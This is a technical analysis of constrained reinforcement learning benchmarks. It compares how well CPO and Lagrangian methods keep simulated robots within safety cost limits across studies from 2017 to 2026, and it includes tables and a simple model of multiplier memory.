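The baseline was primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method. Achiam and colleagues gave it the same trust region, line search and settings as CPO, so the two methods differed only in how they set the multiplier on cost. The baseline started with a multiplier of 0 and added 0.01 times the excess after each update. A rate of 0.001 did worse.

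The 2017 experiments used 5 random seeds per method on the point-mass tasks and 10 on the others. CPO approximately satisfied the cost limit in all five tasks. The baseline often exceeded the limit or overcorrected, though it usually ended training with a policy that met the limit.

The baseline's worst overshoot came on the ant's Circle task, where the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, and then spiked. The multiplier may have risen too slowly to control the cost. In the fixed-penalty experiments on the same task, a penalty weight of 1 was far too weak and a weight of 5 was too strong. If the multiplier is near 0 when the robot starts to run, and the cost then exceeds the limit by 10, the multiplier rises by only 0.1 per update, so it needs ten updates, or a million environment steps, to reach even 1.

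Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks, but it could reduce reward substantially. Achiam and colleagues add that a high starting value would not prevent violations in general, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the robot discovers a new and more dangerous way to earn reward.

In every task of the 2017 experiments except the point mass's Gather task, CPO constrained a shaped cost, which adds to the true cost the predicted probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. The cost curves for these tasks plot the shaped cost. The added term is never negative, so the true cost is at or below the plotted one. For example, if the added probabilities sum to 3 over an episode, a shaped cost of 10 corresponds to a true cost of 7. The curves therefore show that CPO controlled the shaped cost, which left some margin on the true cost.

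### Eighteen tasks in 2019

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym from three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Point has separate controls for steering and driving, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and 12 controls. The tasks are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box to a goal.

The goal tasks have hazards and, at the harder level, fragile vases that the robot must not touch. The button tasks add wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. The push tasks have hazards and, at the harder level, pillars that the robot must not hit. The harder level also has more of these objects. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, and the cost limit is 25 per episode at both levels.

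Ray and colleagues trained CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and the unconstrained algorithms TRPO and PPO with three seeds per task. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million.

To average across tasks whose rewards and costs differ in scale, they divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task. The return and the cost rate are simple ratios. The violation score is

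$$\bar M_C=\frac{\max(0,\ J_C-d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d}$$

where $J_C$ is the final policy's cost per episode. (The published formula also guards against a zero or negative denominator.) If PPO ends with a cost of 75 and CPO with 55, CPO has used 30 of PPO's 50 units of excess, for a score of 0.6. A policy below the limit scores 0, so a cautious run cannot make up for a reckless one. These are the averages over all 18 tasks:

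| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's excess over the cost limit was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method. CPO also incurred more than twice as much cost throughout training, so its poor result does not come from judging only the final policies.

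The robots differ a great deal:

| Robot | CPO return | CPO violation | TRPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.975 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.909 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 1.513 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

Doggo accounts for 60% of CPO's overall violation score. CPO scored above 1 on this robot, but the relevant baseline is unconstrained TRPO, which scored 1.513, because CPO takes its update from TRPO. Compared with TRPO, the constraint removed about 30% of the excess on Doggo and about 60% on Point and Car.

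The Lagrangian methods' compliance on Doggo is also less meaningful than it seems, because they learned almost nothing about the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. Ray and colleagues conclude that constrained algorithms still struggle to learn to walk safely.

Unconstrained agents incur more cost at the harder level, which makes the denominator of the violation score larger. CPO's lower score there (0.428, compared with 0.757 at the easier level) therefore doesn't show that it complied better among denser hazards. If PPO exceeded the limit by 50 in the easier tasks and by 150 in the harder ones, these scores would mean that CPO exceeded it by about 38 and 64.

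### What CPO's higher return is worth

CPO's return was more than twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian, and on Point it matched unconstrained PPO. This does not count in Ray and colleagues' ranking, which considers return only for algorithms whose average violation is zero or within noise of zero. Among those algorithms, one beats another if it does at least as well on both return and cost rate and better on one of them. By this rule, neither Lagrangian method beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

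The rule follows from the purpose of a cost limit. A designer who sets a limit of 25 has decided how much harm is acceptable, and an algorithm can earn more reward by accepting more harm. Unconstrained PPO does this by ignoring cost.

Suppose a designer trains TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, then picks one at random before each episode, using the unconstrained TRPO policy 52% of the time. This mixture has an average return of about 0.72 and a violation score of at most 0.593, the same as CPO's. CPO's return was 0.784, slightly higher than the mixture's, but any method could gain most of CPO's lead over TRPO-Lagrangian by exceeding the cost limit that much.

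The rule is harsh in other cases, ranking a robot that stands still in a safe spot above one that reaches every goal at a cost of 26. On Doggo, the top-ranked algorithms come close to doing nothing. Ray and colleagues accept that other comparison rules suit other situations. CPO's violations on these tasks were larger than in the example, though, with an average excess more than half of unconstrained PPO's.

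### The explanation that came with the results

Ray and colleagues write that "approximation errors in CPO prevent it from fully satisfying constraints" on virtually all of the tasks. They say only that this appears to be the case, and they ran no ablation to test it, such as training CPO with a smaller trust region, larger batches or a more accurate critic. "Approximation errors" could also refer to almost any error in the practical algorithm, from linearizing the cost to the noise in 30 episodes.

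In his PhD thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reprints the Safety Gym results and argues that CPO constrained its surrogate cost correctly, so the errors must lie in the surrogate itself. If he is right, the line search and the closed-form solution did not cause the violations, which leaves the critic, sampling noise and the change in the states that the robot visits as possible causes.

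The argument depends on what "correctly" means. The thesis plots return, cost per episode and cost rate, but not the surrogate. If the surrogate predicted at every update that cost would fall to the limit, and cost stayed high, the predictions were wrong. But under an acceptance test as loose as OmniSafe's, cost could stay above the limit for a long time even if the surrogate were perfectly accurate.

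Achiam also softens the 2017 conclusion in the thesis, describing the comparison as qualitative and the story as complicated. The later chapters turn from CPO to improving Lagrangian methods.

### What changed between the experiments

The two sets of experiments differ in so many ways that the reversal cannot be pinned on any one of them:

| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 18 |
| Seeds per task | 5 or 10 | 3 |
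| Constrained cost | Shaped in four tasks | Unshaped |
| Steps per batch | 50,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 or 60,000 |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Settings | Shared by all algorithms | Hand-tuned for each class of algorithm |
| Lagrangian baseline | One, with CPO's trust region | Two, using TRPO and PPO |

Ray and colleagues infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those CPO had been tested on before. Their evidence is that CPO failed, so explaining the failure by the tasks' difficulty is close to circular. But there are independent reasons to agree that the tasks are harder. In the Circle tasks, the cost depends only on the robot's sideways position, and the boundary never moves, so the cost critic has a simple pattern to learn. A Safety Gym robot has to use simulated lidar to locate dangers in a new layout every episode, and some of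 the dangers move.

Difficulty of control is a weaker explanation, because CPO approximately met its limit with the 2017 humanoid, which has 10 controls and 102 state variables. Changing layouts alone also cannot explain the disagreement. In Gather, the apples and bombs spawn at the start of each episode, so their positions probably varied, yet CPO tracked the limit almost exactly with the point mass. Those episodes lasted only 15 steps, though, which makes it much easier to trace costs to the actions that caused them.

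Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor that supplied the shaped cost. This removed a safety margin and early warning of hazards, which could matter a lot where costs are rare and the critic learns slowly. But the 2017 results limit how much of the disagreement this omission can explain. Achiam and colleagues used no shaping in the point-mass Gather task, and when they switched it off in both ant tasks, CPO nearly met the true limit.

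CPO also had fewer episodes per batch in 2019, which made its estimate of the cost slope noisier, and the larger networks added to that noise. In 2017, each batch had at least 24 recorded steps for each of the 2,048 weights between the policy's hidden layers. In Safety Gym, each batch had fewer than one step per weight between those layers. A noisier cost slope could keep costs above the limit, but no experiment has tested this explanation on these tasks. It also doesn't explain why TRPO-Lagrangian, with networks of the same size, stayed within the limit.

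Some of the settings are also unknown. Ray and colleagues warn that their hand-tuning does not show the best that each class of algorithm can do, and OpenAI called the results preliminary when it released the benchmark. They list the network sizes, batch sizes and cost limit, but not CPO's trust-region radius or the value of $\lambda$ for costs. Setting that $\lambda$ to 1 had made CPO unsafe in the 2017 experiments. Deliberately poor tuning is unlikely, because CPO's lead author was also a joint first author of the benchmark. An error in the code is harder to rule out, because the 2017 and 2019 experiments ran on different software. Later suites that use other implementations of CPO test that possibility better.

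A better baseline explains the other half of the reversal. In 2017, the Lagrangian method used CPO's settings, including a $\lambda$ for costs that Achiam and colleagues chose after CPO took unsafe steps. They tried only two learning rates for the Lagrange multiplier. In 2019, the Lagrangian methods had their own tuning. Achiam's thesis describes a similar reversal in research on rewarding robots and game-playing agents for exploring, where newer methods lost their advantage once other researchers compared them on more equal terms and with a stronger baseline. He speculates that most of the differences between those methods came from tuning.

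But better tuning of the baseline cannot explain why CPO exceeded a fixed limit. The tuning also had less to correct than the reversal suggests, because the 2017 baseline usually met the limit by the end of training, the only point the 2019 violation score measures. In both experiments, Lagrangian methods tended to finish near the limit. The results differ mainly for CPO, whose cost settled at the limit within each run in 2017 but well above it in 2019.

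Safety Gym includes a Circle task that could help narrow down why the results disagree. It is modeled on the 2017 task, and Ray and colleagues provide it for debugging but leave it out of the benchmark. If the 2019 version of CPO met its limit on this task without cost shaping, the code and settings would look sound and the new tasks would be the more likely cause. If it failed there too, the difficulty of the benchmark would be a poor explanation, and the next step would be to restore the 2017 network size, batch size and shaped cost one at a time.

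## Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and later comparisons

The 2019 results for CPO came from one team, using one code base and three seeds per task. Most later comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023. It has goal and button tasks for the Point and Car robots, like those in Safety Gym, and velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold. OmniSafe provides shared implementations of CPO and many other algorithms for these tasks, so researchers with a new method no longer need to write their own baselines.

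OmniSafe's own benchmark trains each algorithm for 10 million steps, in 500 batches of 20,000, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Its example script runs five seeds. The costs below come from the policies at the end of training. The spreads are presumably standard deviations over ten test runs across several seeds, which is how OmniSafe describes them for a companion table. PCPO is a variant of CPO that takes a TRPO step for reward and then projects the policy back onto the cost limit. The PID columns are the TRPO and PPO versions of PID Lagrangian. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the easier and harder levels.

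| Task | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-PID | PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 14.1 ± 3.4 | 10.4 ± 5.2 | 19.5 ± 20.2 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 15.2 ± 3.7 | 14.3 ± 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 4.7 ± 6.7 | 19.1 ± 15.3 | 9.0 ± 11.8 | 3.4 ± 4.8 | 11.2 ± 9.8 | 8.1 ± 9.6 |
| Hopper velocity | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 9.8 | 11.2 ± 10.0 | 14.0 ± 19.3 | 18.8 ± 8.9 | 9.0 ± 4.3 |
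| Humanoid velocity | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 59.6 ± 117.4 | 5.9 ± 9.5 | 7.4 ± 11.3 | 3.8 ± 3.6 |
| Swimmer velocity | 18.2 ± 8.0 | 17.3 ± 1.6 | 22.2 ± 3.9 | 28.0 ± 4.1 | 20.5 ± 9.1 | 19.1 ± 8.3 |
| Walker velocity | 21.9 ± 9.4 | 18.8 ± 5.6 | 15.0 ± 9.3 | 13.5 ± 14.6 | 9.6 ± 8.9 | 14.1 ± 10.3 |
| Point Goal 1 | 28.8 ± 7.8 | 23.0 ± 6.6 | 23.0 ± 8.5 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 21.4 ± 7.0 | 25.7 ± 7.8 |
| Point Goal 2 | 40.8 ± 23.3 | 51.9 ± 47.4 | 26.0 ± 4.7 | 41.2 ± 61.0 | 23.5 ± 11.2 | 48.4 ± 40.6 |
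| Point Button 1 | 40.0 ± 4.5 | 49.4 ± 36.8 | 31.2 ± 20.6 | 20.8 ± 35.8 | 27.9 ± 13.3 | 29.4 ± 12.1 |
| Point Button 2 | 48.9 ± 17.8 | 41.1 ± 12.4 | 25.1 ± 9.0 | 33.7 ± 58.8 | 30.0 ± 9.5 | 28.9 ± 11.3 |
| Car Goal 1 | 43.3 ± 14.4 | 38.4 ± 8.4 | 26.8 ± 5.6 | 21.7 ± 32.1 | 28.9 ± 7.7 | 30.7 ± 7.5 |
| Car Goal 2 | 32.7 ± 3.3 | 48.1 ± 31.2 | 40.0 ± 20.3 | 13.8 ± 24.6 | 17.4 ± 12.1 | 23.5 ± 1.2 |
| Car Button 1 | 37.9 ± 27.4 | 40.5 ± 21.3 | 37.5 ± 31.7 | 55.5 ± 89.6 | 15.2 ± 17.0 | 14.6 ± 9.4 |
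| Car Button 2 | 48.6 ± 29.3 | 49.7 ± 36.5 | 20.4 ± 13.7 | 47.9 ± 103.3 | 27.9 ± 6.4 | 40.0 ± 26.9 |

### Counting the violations

The next table counts the tasks in which each method's average cost is above 25. Tasks at or below 25 count as zero in the average excess. The violation score is Ray and colleagues' measure, calculated here with OmniSafe's PPO results.

| Method | Velocity tasks over the limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 8) | Average excess, navigation | Violation score, navigation | Average reward, navigation |
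|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | 8 | 15.1 | 0.16 | 7.8 |
| PCPO | 0 | 7 | 18.0 | 0.15 | 5.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.03 | 8.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 5 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-PID | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 6 | 6.6 | 0.06 | 2.2 |

Half of the 2019 conclusion holds on the navigation tasks. CPO exceeded the limit on all eight, by an average of 15, which is more than three times TRPO-Lagrangian's excess. If CPO were equally likely to end above or below the limit on each task, it would end above it on all eight only once in 256 times.

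TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on six of the eight navigation tasks, which contradicts the other half of the verdict, that Lagrangian methods mostly comply. On three of those six, its excess was below 2, and a method centered exactly on the limit would exceed it on at least six of eight tasks 14% of the time. TRPO-Lagrangian looks almost as bad as CPO by number of violations, but its excess is clearly smaller. PPO-Lagrangian has fewer violations than TRPO-Lagrangian but twice the average excess.

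CPO's violation score is 0.16, less than half its 2019 score of about 0.36 with Point and Car, although the 2019 average also includes pushing tasks. CPO's score was about 20 times TRPO-Lagrangian's in 2019 and is now about five times as high.

CPO's higher cost also no longer comes with higher reward. In Safety Gym, CPO earned more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's return, but in OmniSafe's navigation tasks the two methods earned about the same reward. On Car Goal 1, CPO earned 25.5 at a cost of 43, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 27.0 at a cost of 27, so CPO was not trading safety for reward there.

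The faults in the library's CPO code do not explain the largest violations either. The units mismatch mostly affects policies whose cost is within a few units of the limit, but CPO ended at a cost of 40 or more on five tasks. If one update can change the cost by about 5, a correct implementation would also take recovery steps at those costs. Either the recovery steps did not lower the true cost as predicted, or the cost was fluctuating widely and training happened to stop near a peak.

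### Why speed limits are easier

CPO met the limit on all six velocity tasks. In these tasks, the cost depends on the robot's current speed, so the critic has little need to predict far ahead, and the robot doesn't have to detect hazards with its sensors. CPO had similar success in the 2017 Circle tasks, where the cost depended only on the robot's sideways position.

The velocity tasks also barely test whether a method can hold a cost at its limit. The limit allows a robot to exceed its speed threshold for 25 steps out of 1,000, which adds little to the distance it can run. On the humanoid task, CPO earned a reward of 6,465 at a cost of 0.2, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 6,624 at a cost of 5.9. CPO used almost none of its allowance and earned only about 2% less than PPO-Lagrangian. A method with a poor estimate of the cost slope can therefore comply by staying far from the limit, with little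 loss of reward. Reward and cost conflict more on Car Goal 1, where unconstrained TRPO, at a cost of 56, earned about a third more reward than the best constrained method.

The button tasks have the opposite problem. On Car Button 1, unconstrained TRPO earned a reward of 22.0 at a cost of 343, but none of the six constrained methods earned more than 0.9. Their costs come from robots that never learned the task, so they are weak evidence of how well a method balances reward against cost.

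### Two suites with their own code

Two other benchmarks implement CPO independently of OmniSafe, and their developers were not promoting a new algorithm. They reach different conclusions.

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared seven constrained methods with TRPO on combinations of eight robots and four tasks: reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing moving targets and defending an area. Some of the dangers are "ghosts" that move towards the robot. All methods used the same small networks and trust region, and the researchers tuned each method's own settings. Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs overall. CPO and PCPO kept their rewards close to those of unconstrained TRPO but became less safe as the robots became more complex. Zhao and colleagues note that Ray and colleagues found the same pattern.

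However, they set the cost limit to zero, which favors the Lagrangian methods for reasons that mostly don't apply at a limit of 25. Because costs are never negative, the Lagrange multiplier can then only rise, so the penalty on cost grows until the robot stops incurring any or training ends. This would explain why the Lagrangian methods gave up so much reward on the more complex robots.

CPO has the reverse problem at a limit of zero. A policy that never incurs a cost has the lowest possible cost return, and a smooth function has a slope of zero at its minimum. With $c=0$ and $b=0$, every step satisfies $c+b^{T}x\le 0$, so CPO's linear model permits any step in the trust region, including one straight towards a hazard. The danger would appear only in the curvature, which the model leaves out. The estimated slope will not be exactly zero, but in a batch without costs it consists entirely of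 critic errors. *GUARD* therefore supports the 2019 ranking under conditions that are unusually hard for CPO.

Gronauer (2022) found no such ranking in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. His suite uses the PyBullet physics simulator and combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) with four tasks. Circle and Gather follow the 2017 tasks, Reach resembles Safety Gym's goal task, and Run requires the robot to stay between two boundaries and below a speed threshold. Cost limits range from 0.2 in the Gather tasks to 25, and training runs last between 3.2 million and 96 million steps. The table summarizes his results over all 16 tasks, with rewards as a fraction of unconstrained TRPO's. PDO is his version of the 2017 Lagrangian baseline.

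| Method | Tasks over the limit (of 16) | Largest cost, relative to the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| PCPO | 2 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| PDO | 4 | 5.72 | 0.43 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit on 13 tasks, and CPO's violations were smaller. CPO earned less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian, unlike in Safety Gym. PDO's costs on three of the four Run tasks were between 3.6 and 5.7 times the limit. In those tasks, robots learn to run and break the limit within a few updates. This fits the 2017 experiments, in which the baseline's cost spiked when the ant learned to run.

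The comparison is lenient towards every method. For CPO, Gronauer tried nine combinations of trust-region radius and $\lambda$ for costs on each task. He reported the combination with the most reward among those whose average cost over four seeds met the limit. If a method had no tendency to comply, and each combination independently had a one-half chance of ending below the limit, at least one of the nine would comply in 511 cases out of 512. A method can still fail this test, as PDO did, but passing it means only that compliant settings exist. Gronauer also reports that no single configuration worked across all tasks and that every method was very sensitive to its settings.

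He attributes CPO's compliance largely to the exploration noise. The policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose variance $\varepsilon$ he reduced linearly from 0.5 towards zero during training, and he tested the final policies without noise. He contrasts this with the constant noise in Safety Gym. His tables include no CPO runs with constant noise, so the size of the effect is unknown.

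There is a plausible reason for it beyond the removal of random mistakes. When two policies have the same variance and their mean actions differ by $\Delta\mu$, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{KL}=\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\varepsilon}$$

A radius of $\delta$ lets the mean action move by $\sqrt{2\delta\varepsilon}$ in a typical state. At $\delta=0.001$, this is about 0.03 at the start of training and 0.003 once the variance has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value. Annealing the noise therefore shortens the steps even at a fixed radius.

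Gronauer's CPO runs also used smaller trust-region radii from the start, of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001, compared with 0.01 in 2017. Their batches contained 64 to 128 episodes, compared with 30 for Safety Gym's simpler robots. These conditions should all reduce CPO's errors, but the small radii may also explain its low reward, because each update changes the policy very little. The results are the best available hint that shorter steps and more data make CPO comply with cost limits, but we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

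### CPO as a baseline in 2026

Researchers who propose new methods still use CPO as a baseline. Two papers from 2026 trained OmniSafe's CPO for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Because both used the same library, they do not test whether its code causes CPO's cost violations.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose a Lagrangian method that adds an extra penalty when the policy exceeds the limit. The penalty is weaker where the cost slope is steep, to avoid overcorrecting. They trained five seeds per task and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values, over the last 100 updates. C-TRPO is Milosevic and colleagues' method with a reshaped trust region. The costs on the four navigation tasks, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

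| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 24.8 ± 0.2 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 25.1 ± 3.7 | 23.7 ± 0.4 |
| Point Button | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.7 | 24.1 ± 4.7 | 24.0 ± 1.7 | 24.4 ± 0.3 |
| Car Goal | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 28.3 ± 0.5 | 26.8 ± 2.0 | 24.6 ± 2.7 | 24.0 ± 0.4 |
| Car Button | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 34.8 ± 1.4 | 25.8 ± 2.2 | 32.7 ± 4.9 | 23.4 ± 0.8 |

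CPO exceeded the cost limit by much less here than in OmniSafe's benchmark. On Car Goal, the excess was 2.4 instead of 18, with the same library, batch size and number of steps. The rewards show that these are the easier versions of the tasks. Averaging over 100 updates smooths out swings that a test of the last policy would catch at a random point, and the interquartile mean discards the worst values. CPO still exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, and also on the hopper velocity task, where its cost was 28.1.

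Belouadah and colleagues also measure how often and for how long each method breaks the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training. Violation frequency is the share of the remaining updates at which the average cost is above the limit, and time to safety is the number of updates from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. They report both in detail for CSPO and five other methods that do not use second-order trust-region steps, but not for CPO.

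PPO-Lagrangian often exceeded the cost limit even when its final average cost was below or close to it. On Point Goal, its average was 22.0, which is below the limit, but its cost was above the limit at about 112 of the last 350 updates, and each violation lasted seven updates on average, or 140,000 environment steps. On Car Button, its average was only 0.8 above the limit, but its cost was above the limit at 214 of the 350 updates. CSPO was above the limit at 66 updates on Point Goal and 116 on Car Button, and typically recovered in three to five updates.

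Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, count episodes rather than averages. Their main measure is the share of episodes in the last 20% of training whose cost was within the limit, and they trained six seeds per task:

| Task | CPO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 26% | 99% |
| Car Goal 1 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| Point Circle 1 | 78% | 99% |
| Car Circle 1 | 58% | nearly 100% |

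CPO constrains the average episode cost, not the share of episodes within the limit. But episode costs usually include a few very high values, which leave most episodes below the average, so a policy that stays within the limit of 25 in only 26% of episodes almost certainly has an average cost well above 25.

CPO did better on the Circle tasks, which derive from the 2017 experiments, without cost shaping. This supports the view that the change of tasks explains part of the disagreement between the 2017 and 2019 results. But the Circle episodes are also half as long, and each update used 40 of them, compared with 16 for the Goal tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks. With a standard deviation of 30, an average over 16 episodes has a standard error of 7.5, which is larger than in Safety Gym.

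SteinGate uses CPO as its optimizer and adds a rule for switching between updates that maximize reward and updates that only reduce cost. After each batch, it compares the distribution of episode costs with a model of acceptable behavior and switches to reducing cost when they differ too much. By default, the model's costs between zero and the limit average about 7, so SteinGate starts to reduce costs long before their average reaches the limit of 25, much as if the limit were lower. SteinGate kept nearly all episodes within the limit while using the same optimizer, so CPO's cost-reducing steps evidently can work on these tasks. They also lowered the reward. In compliant episodes on Point Goal 1, SteinGate's reward was 9.8, compared with 19.2 for CPO.

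Chemingui and colleagues also tested PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and reported that both stayed above the limit for long periods. By contrast, PPO-Lagrangian was below the limit on Point Goal and Point Button in Belouadah and colleagues' results.

### Whose numbers to believe

Researchers who propose a new method benefit when the baselines perform poorly. This can bias comparisons even without cheating, because they spend more time tuning their own method than its competitors. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's penalty strength to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, but used the same multiplier settings for PPO-Lagrangian on every task. Chemingui and colleagues designed SteinGate to limit the number of episodes that exceed the cost limit, and then ranked the methods by that number.

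This interest affects comparisons with the new method more than comparisons between baselines, since the researchers gain nothing when CPO beats PPO-Lagrangian or the reverse. Both papers are therefore more useful than their main claims suggest for judging whether CPO violates limits more than Lagrangian methods do. But their results differ. CPO is clearly worse in one, while both kinds of method exceed the limit in the other.

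The five comparisons also measure cost in different ways:

| Comparison | Cost limit | What the reported cost describes | Settings for CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 25 | Policies after training | Library defaults |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | Cost relative to unconstrained TRPO, at the end and over all of training | Shared by all methods |
| Gronauer | 0.2 to 25 | Policies after training, without exploration noise | Best of nine for each task |
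| Belouadah and colleagues | 25 | Middle half of values over the last 100 updates | The same for every task |
| Chemingui and colleagues | 25 | Share of compliant episodes in the last 20% of training | Library implementation, with core settings shared by all methods |

An average can mislead even with a single measure. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 59.6 on OmniSafe's humanoid task has a standard deviation of 117.4. Four runs with a cost near zero and one with a cost of about 300 would give almost exactly these figures, so the method may have complied in four runs and failed badly in one. Judged by the mean, this is a clear violation, but the interquartile mean would be close to zero and suggest compliance.

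An average below the limit can hide failures in the same way. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost of 21.7 on Car Goal 1 is under the limit of 25, but its standard deviation is 32.1. With that mean, the standard deviation could be at most 8.5 if every result were between 0 and 25, so some results must have been far above 25.

Results close to the limit are the hardest to interpret. On Point Goal 1, OmniSafe reports an average cost of 28.8 for CPO, which is over the limit of 25, and 23.0 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which is under it. If the individual results follow normal distributions with the reported spreads, about 69% of CPO's results are over the limit, but so are about 41% of TRPO-Lagrangian's. Training a single robot with either method therefore carries a substantial risk of getting an unsafe one. If the spread of 7.8 reflects differences between seeds, CPO's excess of 3.8 is only about one standard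 error with five seeds, and it would take about 16 seeds to reach two standard errors.

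## Why a Lagrange multiplier with memory can correct what CPO repeats

In the Safety Gym benchmark, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian used networks and batches of the same size, so their critics and slope estimates probably had similar errors. Yet Ray and colleagues note that the Lagrangian methods more or less reliably enforced the limit "despite approximation errors". This is probably because a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, while CPO calculates a new one each time.

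In the 2017 comparison by Achiam and colleagues, both methods moved the policy in the direction $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$ and differed only in the multiplier $\nu$. In the earlier example, where the policy's cost of 28 is 3 over the limit, CPO's multiplier is 1.2. Half of this offsets the cost that a step towards reward would add, and the other half responds to the excess.

Suppose an error in the cost slope keeps the cost at 28. If the gradients stay the same, CPO calculates a multiplier of 1.2 at every update, because it never compares the cost it predicted for an update with the cost it measured afterwards. A Lagrangian method that starts from the same multiplier with a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.03 at each update. After a hundred updates, its multiplier is 4.2, and the weight on cost in the objective has risen from 55% to 81%.

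### A model of the steady excess

A simple model shows how errors that CPO cannot detect add up. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. If $c$ is the current excess over the limit, the excess after one update is

$$c_{\text{next}}=(1-\rho)\,c+e$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the excess that the update really removes, and $e$ is the cost that its errors add. The excess stops changing when the amount removed, $\rho c$, equals the amount added, so it settles at $e/\rho$. With $e=2$ and $\rho=0.2$ it settles at 10, which means a cost of 35 against a limit of 25.

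The earlier examples are special cases. The curvature error has $e=5$ and $\rho=1$, and the tilted slope has $e=3$ and $\rho=1$. Also overestimating the slope's length lowers $\rho$ to 0.5, which doubles the excess.

The model assumes that $e$ and $\rho$ are constant, which is doubtful for a large excess. If one update can change the predicted cost by at most 5, an excess of 10 triggers recovery steps, which avoid errors caused by pursuing reward. The model is therefore most plausible when the excess is small enough that one update is predicted to remove it. The errors may also change during training. If they average zero, so does the excess, and $e$ may jump if the robot discovers a faster and more dangerous way to move.

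### What accumulation guarantees

The Lagrangian rule, with learning rate $\alpha$, changes the multiplier by at least $\alpha c$ at every update. Adding up $K$ updates gives a limit on the average excess:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\ \le\ \frac{\nu_{\text{end}}-\nu_{\text{start}}}{\alpha K}$$

If the multiplier starts at 0 and ends at 3 after 333 updates with $\alpha=0.01$, the cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.9 on average. This bound holds no matter how wrong the critic and the cost slope are, because the update rule uses only the measured cost. The multiplier can settle above zero only where the average cost equals the limit.

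The guarantee fails if the multiplier never stops rising. An average excess of 10 over the same run would push it to 33, where cost makes up 97% of the objective. If cost stays high at that point, the cost-reducing steps aren't working, and more memory would not help. The inequality also limits only the average, so a run can satisfy it while half its policies exceed the limit.

### The price of memory

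The model can show the drawback if the update also subtracts an accumulated correction $m$:

$$c_{\text{next}}=(1-\rho)\,c+e-m,\qquad m_{\text{next}}=m+a\,c$$

The only resting point is now $c=0$ with $m=e$. How the cost gets there depends on the gain $a$. Starting from a cost of 35 with $m=0$, and with $e$ and $\rho$ as before:

| Gain $a$ | Cost after 10 updates | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
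| 0 (no memory) | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 0.01 | 32.4 | 28.9 | 26.8 |
| 0.05 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 32.6 |

At a gain of 0.01, the cost approaches the limit without crossing it but is still above the limit after 30 updates. At 0.05, the cost overshoots by about 3 and then settles. At 0.2, it swings between about 15 and 35 indefinitely, and at higher gains the swings grow.

A multiplier with memory also lags behind an error that keeps increasing. If $e$ rises by 0.1 per update and the gain is 0.05, the correction keeps pace only when the cost is 2 above the limit, so the cost stays at 27 until $e$ stops rising. CPO has the advantage when conditions change suddenly, as when the ant learned to run in the 2017 experiments, because its multiplier responds to the new gradients immediately.

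### Control theory and PID Lagrangian

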